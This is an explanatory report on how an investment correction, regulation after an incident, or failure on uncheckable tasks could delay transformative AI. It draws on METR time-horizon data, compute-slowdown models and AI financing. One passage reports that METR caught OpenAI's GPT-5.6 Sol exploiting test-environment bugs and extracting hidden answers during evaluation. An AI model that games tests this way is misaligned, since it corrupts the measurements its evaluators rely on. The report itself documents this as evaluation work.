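# Three scenarios that could delay transformative AI for decades: an investment correction, regulation after an incident, and failure on tasks that cannot be checked

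## What a delay of decades would mean

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival range from next year to the second half of the century. Many of the earlier forecasts rest on the assumptions that investors will keep funding data centres and chips, that governments will not stop development, and that the skill AI systems gain on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to work that is hard to check. If one of these assumptions fails, transformative AI will come later, perhaps by months or by decades (twenty years or more).

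### Definitions, and the difference between late and delayed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. AGI might not be transformative at first, because "transformative" describes AI's effects, and firms could take years to reorganise their work around it. A timeline is a forecast of when AI of a stated level will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution. The best-known recent timelines are for AGI or narrower milestones, which serve as stand-ins for transformative AI.

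The same forecasters, using the same evidence, can give different answers depending on the milestone. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published new forecasts on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. For AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, they gave a 35–65% chance before 2028. Journalists could call either milestone AGI, but a forecaster at the low end of that range thinks the first will probably arrive by the end of 2027 and the second probably won't.

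Some forecasters don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on how to grade the report's predictions, Jason Lee (2026) points out that Benaich never says what would count as AGI.

A delay is the time between when AI of a stated level arrives and when it would have arrived without some event, such as a crash or a ban. If AGI arrives in 2050 but would otherwise have arrived in 2030, the delay is twenty years. There is no delay if it would have arrived in 2050 anyway. Nobody can observe when AGI would otherwise have arrived, so every claim about a delay depends on a forecast of that date.

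Asking forecasters for an AGI date "if AI shares crash" does not avoid this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post on open problems in forecasting, distinguishes such conditional forecasts from causal ones. Investors might sell because new models had disappointed them, in which case the later AGI date would partly reflect the disappointing models as well as the crash.

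### Three ways to be delayed

Transformative AI could be delayed for decades if development stops and later restarts, if it slows permanently, or if it continues at full speed but transformative AI requires something that more spending does not supply.

Suppose a milestone is *D* years away at the present pace, and the pace drops permanently to a fraction *r* of what it was. The milestone then takes *D*/*r* years to reach, a delay of *D*(1/*r* − 1). At half the pace, a milestone ten years away arrives ten years late. If the slowdown lasts only *L* years and the milestone is not reached during it, the delay is *L*(1 − *r*), so ten years at half pace cause a delay of five years. If progress stops completely for *L* years (*r* = 0), the delay is *L* years.

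A temporary disruption cannot delay transformative AI by longer than it lasts unless it also slows progress afterwards, which might happen if research teams scatter and nobody rebuilds them. The delay might also be shorter than the disruption, if chips and ideas accumulate during a stop and developers catch up once it ends. If current methods lack something that transformative AI needs, the delay has no such limit. It lasts until somebody finds what is missing, and scores on existing tests may keep rising in the meantime.

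An investment correction, a fall in AI asset prices and funding, would mainly slow progress. A fall in share prices alone, like the sell-off of late 2026, need not slow research. Progress slows when companies cut capital spending on data centres and chips, and it stays slower for as long as the cuts last. Whether a correction could delay transformative AI for decades therefore depends mostly on whether the cuts are lasting or temporary.

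Regulation after a severe incident would mainly cause a temporary stop, in which a government bans the training of larger models and later lifts the ban. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 were brief, voluntary versions of this. Permanent rules that make each new model slower to build would instead cause a lasting slowdown.

In the third scenario, AI systems fail at tasks that cannot be checked. Developers train current models partly with verifiable rewards, which are training signals computed by an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Strategy and research taste have no easy check of that kind. If skill at checkable tasks does not carry over to them, spending more on the same training improves performance only on the checkable tasks. No event interrupts progress in this scenario, so "delay" here has the looser sense of arriving later than in a world where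 the skill did carry over, which is the world that many short timelines describe.

### METR's time horizon

Much of the argument about pace refers to one measurement, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The paper comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do on their own.

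METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. For some tasks it lacks reliable timings and uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to predict the agent's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, measured by how long it takes a person. The agent usually finishes several times faster.

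The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. By late 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) put the doubling time at four months. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours.

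METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable because the curve needs a good number of tasks that the model fails to locate the point where success falls to 50%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks run to 16 hours or more, so a success or two among them can change the result substantially. Readings below that limit can also be very uncertain. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

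When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden answers. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those attempts, and that METR trusted none of the figures.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's replacement for the overstretched suite on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities still improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

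Even a precisely measured time horizon would cover only a narrow range of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and their lengths are based on how long they take someone new to the job. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

The gap also appears inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared the benchmark with company data on real research work. He found that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from the benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

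That is a strong objection to reading the chart as a measure of office work, but a weaker one to the claim that progress is fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows success on research tasks of two to four hours rising from 23% in March to 46% in October. By rough interpolation, OpenAI's agents have an even chance of completing a task of about two hours. On real work, success seems to decline slowly as tasks get longer, so the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are far shorter than those they complete half the time. These figures are also OpenAI's estimates of its own product.

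### The baseline forecasts and their conditions

The most careful of the long forecasts comes from a panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events. Its definition of AGI has two parts:

- a commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks
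- running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour

The institute then asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does happen, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

News reports tend to leave out the condition. Multiplying by the probability that the condition holds gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an unconditional median around 2057. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

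The AI Futures forecasts are more than twenty years earlier, and the definitions do not explain the gap, because AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would need more ability than the institute's definition requires. The largest of many influences on the AI Futures group was a new report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

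Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They then extrapolated several recent trends, and most of the resulting dates for a superhuman AI researcher fell between early 2027 and mid-2028.

The public evidence is thin. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it allowed several interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the faster pace. METR is confident that faster growth in the computation used to train the models did not cause it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the shift but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat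 under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found a consensus, even among those who worry most about AI, that extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Crashes and regulation |
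|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, by panel agreement | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | No exclusion, so the answers should allow for both |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, by panel agreement | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Same |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |
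| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Not stated separately; same post |

The last column affects how much delay to add to each forecast. The institute attached no condition about markets or laws, so panellists who expected a crash should already have given later dates, and adding years for a crash to the 2050 median would count it twice. The AI Futures group's forecast excludes deliberate slowdowns through regulation or voluntary pauses. It covers a market crash in principle, but because it extrapolates recent trends, it makes little allowance for an interruption in funding.

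Neither baseline deserves much trust. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that no forecast looked especially reliable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous eighteen months of AI progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most, and that AI experts did too. The institute's own survey shows the same tendency. Its panel expected the best 80% time horizon to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. These underestimates are a reason to think 2050 is too late, though eighteen months of benchmark results are weak evidence about the last steps to AGI.

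The setback needed to delay transformative AI by decades differs greatly between the two baselines. If the short baseline is the end of 2027, about a year away, a delay of decades means arrival in 2047 or later. A slowdown alone would have to cut the pace of progress to about a twentieth and hold it there. The same delay could also come from a twenty-year stop, or from a necessary ingredient that nobody finds until the late 2040s. If the baseline is 2050, the same delay means arrival in 2070, and a lasting fall to 55% of the present pace would be enough. Both figures assume that progress would otherwise be steady, which the AI Futures group does not expect.

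## How slower growth in compute becomes years of delay

A market crash or a ban on large training runs would delay AI mainly by leaving developers with less compute, the computation used to train, test and run AI systems. Estimating the length of the delay requires a model of how progress depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a simple one for METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate.

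### The model

The model has four quantities:

- *Y*, the 50% time horizon in minutes
- *C*, the compute a developer spends on training
- *E*, the compute it spends on experiments with new methods
- *A*, the quality of its algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on training compute

The first equation, *Y* = *F*(*AC*), makes the horizon depend on "effective" compute, so doubling *A* helps exactly as much as doubling *C*. The second describes how algorithms improve over time:

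d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Economists use the same equation for research in general. A higher λ means extra experiments bring more improvement, and a higher β means each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. That rate can stay constant only if *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, which requires *A* to grow λ/β times as fast as *E*. If developers also divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate as total research compute, and the two equations combine into one:

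growth rate of *Y* = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of (*E* + *C*)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates, which in this model can happen only if γ is constant. With γ constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

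Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their training methods and differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for how much training data the models had for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon nearly three times as long. However, two families provide little evidence, and the line flattens slightly at the top.

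The model also leaves out human researchers, which could exaggerate the effect of compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added them and let staff numbers keep growing, halving compute growth still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%.

To forecast delays, they used OpenAI's projections of its computing costs up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep rising at the historical rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 pace. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute roughly follows the old trend until 2028 and then grows more slowly.

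| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches most of the easier ones before 2028, while compute is still growing fast. The flattening line may mean that γ falls as compute grows, which would make the delays longer. In a version of the model that includes this effect, the milestone for one-week tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

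These delays come from slower growth in compute, not a crash, and OpenAI was projecting growth throughout. The calendar dates are already outdated because they are based on a doubling every seven months, and the recent pace is closer to every four. The proportionality between compute and horizons is more useful because anyone can apply it to a newer trend.

### How slow progress would have to become

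The following calculation is arithmetic, not a forecast from any of these sources. Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours. A person's working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach year-long tasks in about 2.3 years. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take about four years.

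The same seven doublings would take 20 years if each took about 34 months. A 20-year delay, added to the original 2.3 years, would require about 38 months per doubling.

A year-long horizon is not the same as transformative AI, and the trend may not hold that far. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that the horizon will reach one working month (167 hours) by the end of 2027 if it doubles every four months, or by the end of 2029 if it doubles every seven. The post advises against extrapolating much further, because by then AI systems should be automating large parts of AI research.

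In the Whitfill model, going from 4 months per doubling to 34 requires compute growth to fall to about an eighth of its current rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At an eighth of that rate, capacity would double every five years, growing about 15% a year.

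That is a more severe slump than it sounds, because chips keep improving. Suppose a dollar buys 30% more computation each year. With flat spending, compute would still grow by 30% a year, which is too fast for the 20-year path. For compute to grow by only 15% a year, spending would have to fall by more than a tenth every year. After 20 years, it would be less than a tenth of what it was at the start.

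If compute stopped growing, the same equations give a much longer delay. Algorithms would still improve, but ever more slowly, since ideas get harder to find and the number of experiments stays the same. With the paper's estimates, and λ set to 1 for illustration, the horizon would grow only about fourfold in 20 years, from 16 hours to under 70. This result depends heavily on the assumption that experiments are the only input to research, which would no longer hold if an AI system could do research itself.

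### Longer waits for data centres and chip plants

Compute could grow more slowly even if investors stay enthusiastic. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argues that bigger AI projects take longer to get from planning to deployment. Renting chips for less than $30 million takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A data centre costing around $3 billion takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. A project costing around $300 billion would need more chips than existing plants can supply, and a new chip plant takes four to five years.

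Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for new compute. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather pay for one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next, so longer waits postpone each decision and slow growth. In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was expanding it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, somebody would build a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer waits, Epoch expects it around 2035.

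As a rough calculation, taking ten years instead of five to reach a trillion dollars halves the average growth rate of spending. In the Whitfill model, the seven doublings would then take at most 4.7 years instead of 2.3, and less if chips improve in the meantime. Longer lead times could therefore delay progress by years, but not by decades unless something else slowed it as well.

The waits might also turn out shorter. Epoch notes that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, rather than the typical one to two years, and that developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Governments could pay for much larger steps up front. Companies can also keep increasing the compute in their biggest training runs for a year or two by moving it from other uses. Epoch acknowledges that the effect could be half the size it estimates. But its estimates also leave out local opposition,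 which could lengthen the waits. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

### A project with a tenth of the compute

A crash or a treaty might take away compute that developers already have, which is worse than slower growth. The Whitfill model does not describe this case well, because it gives only the long-run rate of progress and leaves out the transition after a sudden cut. A cut reduces how much compute a company can use each month from then on, but the company keeps the models it has already trained.

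A modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model allows for this. In a 2026 simulation, a project that lost 90% of its research compute progressed about six times more slowly in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

1. Capability depends on all the effective compute that has gone into the best model. After the cut, the project adds to that total at a tenth of the previous rate, so progress at first slows by a factor of ten.
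2. Progress then partly recovers. Better algorithms keep raising the value of each new unit of compute, and the total eventually grows as fast as the algorithms improve.
3. Algorithms themselves improve more slowly, because the project can run fewer experiments. Call the fall in research effort *f*, which is smaller than ten.
4. A project with less compute needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and better algorithms are harder to find. How much harder depends on β, which has the same meaning as in the Whitfill model.

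Combining these steps gives the overall slowdown, *N*:

*N* = (*f* × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), the slowdown *N* is equal to *f*. If they get harder very quickly, *N* approaches the full factor of ten. With *f* = 4 and β = 1, for example, *N* is the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

The comparison is between a project whose compute stays at its present level and one whose compute falls to a tenth of that level and stays there. If AGI were one year away at the present level, a sixfold slowdown would delay it by five years. If it were four years away, the delay would be 20 years. So a tenfold cut could delay AGI by decades, but only if a fair amount of work remains and nobody restores the compute during that time.

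The estimate could be too low or too high. The simulation never requires the project to train a model from scratch, which would take far longer with little compute, so the slowdown could be larger. When the cut comes two years before AI can automate coding, the median falls to about five. The estimate also relies on a poll of AI researchers for one of its main inputs, how much research depends on experiments.

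### Can AI make up for missing compute?

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave out AI's contribution to research. They assume that experiments, rather than the supply of human or automated researchers, limit progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster on the same hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that one could happen. Once AI can do all of AI research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and better software doesn't require new factories. If so, a shortage of chips would delay AI only until it could do its own research.

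Some recent evidence counts against a fixed link between compute and time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend since 2024, argues that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed. Companies found that they could improve models with larger-scale reinforcement learning, a new method that used only a fraction of their total training compute. If they can find more such methods during a compute shortage, the Whitfill model overstates the delay.

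**The condition for self-sustaining progress.** Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong AI's contribution would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress speeds up even though staff, compute and other outside inputs stay constant. The feedback runs in a loop: better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when its input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of these three numbers is greater than one:

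- the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year
- the gain in research effort from more capable models, for which there is almost no direct evidence
- the gain in capability from better algorithms, about 6.5 when they measure capability with an exponential version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks

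Each additional point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point gain in model capability has been raising engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Later, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

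The 15% threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of this rate differ widely. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

Cunningham and colleagues list several broader estimates. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), and Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), estimated progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Whitfill and colleagues and Anson Ho, in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), estimated progress across all of training. The last column of the table gives the 15% threshold recalculated for each estimate, with the other inputs unchanged.

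| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5× | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5× | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 13% |
| Anson Ho | 10× | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point is large enough for a self-sustaining acceleration with the last estimate, but too small with the first four. The 95% confidence interval from Whitfill and colleagues, about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, is wider than the spread between the estimates. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than 1 and every threshold in the table should be higher.

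Gundlach and colleagues find that algorithms improve faster for large models than for small ones. This suggests that in a shortage, developers without enough compute for large models would also lose some of the algorithmic progress.

**How much AI speeds up research now.** Developers report much larger speedups from AI than direct measurements show. METR (2026) found that AI made open-source developers 19% slower in early 2025. In a follow-up with newer AI tools, developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The true gain could be much higher, because the experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

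At Anthropic, by contrast, staff told METR in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that doubling were real and applied to all research, it would exceed the 15% threshold as long as the two models were less than five index points apart. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Staff gave them quickly in informal polls, and making one person faster does not speed up a company by the same amount.

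METR instead bases its estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up on benchmark scores. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

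METR also acknowledges, according to Infobae, that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is. It saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold up progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He wrote that sharing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

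In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors on its own, less than a year away. He concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The case for continuing acceleration therefore depends heavily on unreleased models.

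METR rules out only faster growth in *training* compute, so Garicano and Imas could still be right that rising spending explains much of the faster pace. Companies also pay for the compute that runs their AI assistants, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows how quickly that use can grow. Naam also found a gap between benchmarks and real research, so a doubling in the growth of benchmark scores may exaggerate how much research has sped up. Anthropic's index, like the benchmarks, covers tasks that are easy to check.

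AI progress can double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows this with a model in which more productive research speeds up progress but leaves the strength of the feedback unchanged. Self-amplification could also begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. We therefore can't tell from METR's figure of 1.9 whether AI could keep advancing on a fixed supply of chips.

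Another practical difficulty is that automated researchers run on compute. A company short of chips would have fewer automated researchers and fewer chips for testing their ideas. This matters less if more thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well it can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

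AI might also speed up only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", which end when the remaining parts become bottlenecks or the improved part reaches a ceiling. For instance, if a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, optimisation can at most double its speed.

Even a modest contribution from AI would shorten the delays considerably. Suppose compute grows so slowly that the horizon doubles only every 34 months, and AI then speeds up progress by a further factor of 1.9. Each doubling would take about 18 months, and the seven doublings to year-long tasks would take about 10 years instead of 20. This may overstate the speedup, since the present four-month pace already includes some help from AI and a compute shortage would reduce that help. Scarce compute alone would therefore cause a delay of decades only if AI contributed little to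 its own development for most of that time.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economic feedback loop alongside the technological one, in which more capable AI raises output and the extra output pays for further research. A crash would weaken this loop even if AI were just as useful to researchers as before. AI companies are particularly exposed because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, outside investors pay for most of their research, and investors can change their minds much faster than customers.

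## How the AI build-out is financed, and the sell-off of late 2026

If outside investors lost interest in AI, the effect on compute would depend on how much of the build-out they fund. The largest builders used to pay for it from their own profits. In 2026 most have spent more than their businesses bring in, covering the difference with savings, loans and sales of shares.

### The cash of the large cloud companies

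The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud-computing services. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up the planned spending of four hyperscalers and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
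| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion |
| Total | up to $828 billion |

Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as warehouses and rockets.

PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) uses company filings and replaces SpaceX with Oracle in the group. These five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. That was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated. Only Microsoft had positive free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending).

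The shortfall is small relative to total spending, since operations brought in $198.6 billion, enough to pay for 86% of it. If the five companies lost all outside funding and could pool this cash, they could still spend almost 1.9 times as much as a year earlier. In practice they would have to spend less than that, because Microsoft would not give its surplus to competitors and the companies also need the cash to pay dividends and debts.

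The need for outside money will probably grow. According to Infobae's *El BCE ve "paralelismos" entre el auge del endeudamiento de la IA* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) cites expectations that the large American technology companies' capital spending will total about $5.5 trillion by 2030. The ECB estimates that AI will require total investment of more than 3% of US GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, considerably more than earlier major innovations needed.

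### Borrowing, on and off the balance sheet

Hyperscalers have sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the American market this year, as Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reports from the ECB's analysis. The US Federal Reserve uses a broader measure that includes other companies building computing infrastructure. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, gives its figure as $680 billion of new debt by October, about five times the amount for all of 2023. This borrowing now makes up nearly a third of new investment-grade debt from companies outside finance, compared with less than 6% three years ago. (Investment-grade debt is debt that rating agencies consider fairly safe.)

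Companies have promised far more than they have borrowed. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. A hyperscaler signs a long lease on a data centre that a developer has yet to build.
2. The developer uses the promised rent to get a loan from banks, bond investors or private funds, and builds the data centre.
3. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler records the lease on its balance sheet only when the data centre comes into use.

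*European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which was built by a joint venture 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. This arrangement kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet.

The Federal Reserve counted these obligations at seven companies and found more than $1 trillion in leases that have not started and more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees, according to the Irish Times' *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026). Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer pays for a service whether or not it uses it. Under a residual value guarantee, a company promises to make up the difference if an asset later sells for less than an agreed price. The seven companies should have about $800 billion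 of AI-related debt on their balance sheets by the end of the year. The ECB, which used a different method and included Anthropic, found more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations.

These sums will buy data centres, chips and electricity, so they are not losses, but they would be hard to cancel in a downturn. Existing contracts would keep some construction going for a while, and the payments would leave less cash for new projects. Lichtenberg reports that the ECB expects the full debt to appear gradually on balance sheets and credit ratings to worsen if earnings disappoint.

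Companies can also sell shares to raise money they never have to repay. Realtid reports an ECB estimate that companies going public in the United States will raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025. SpaceX listed its shares in June and Anthropic on 19 November.

### Private credit and companies that rent out chips

Private credit is lending by investment funds rather than by banks or through public bond markets. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, wrote in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that private credit's role was growing rapidly. In January they considered the risks to financial stability moderate. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that 87% of the financial professionals the New York Fed surveyed in the autumn named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring, though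 it surveyed only 23.

The most exposed borrowers are "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which buy AI chips and rent them out. They borrow heavily to buy more chips and have little income apart from the rent, whereas Amazon can support its data centres with profits from other businesses.

Views differ on how fragile this funding is. Slok (2026), in a paper for an ECB forum, argues that it is more stable than the bank loans behind earlier booms because much of it comes from pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds. Bank depositors can withdraw their money overnight, whereas a pension fund with obligations 20 years ahead can wait for a data centre to pay off over 20 years.

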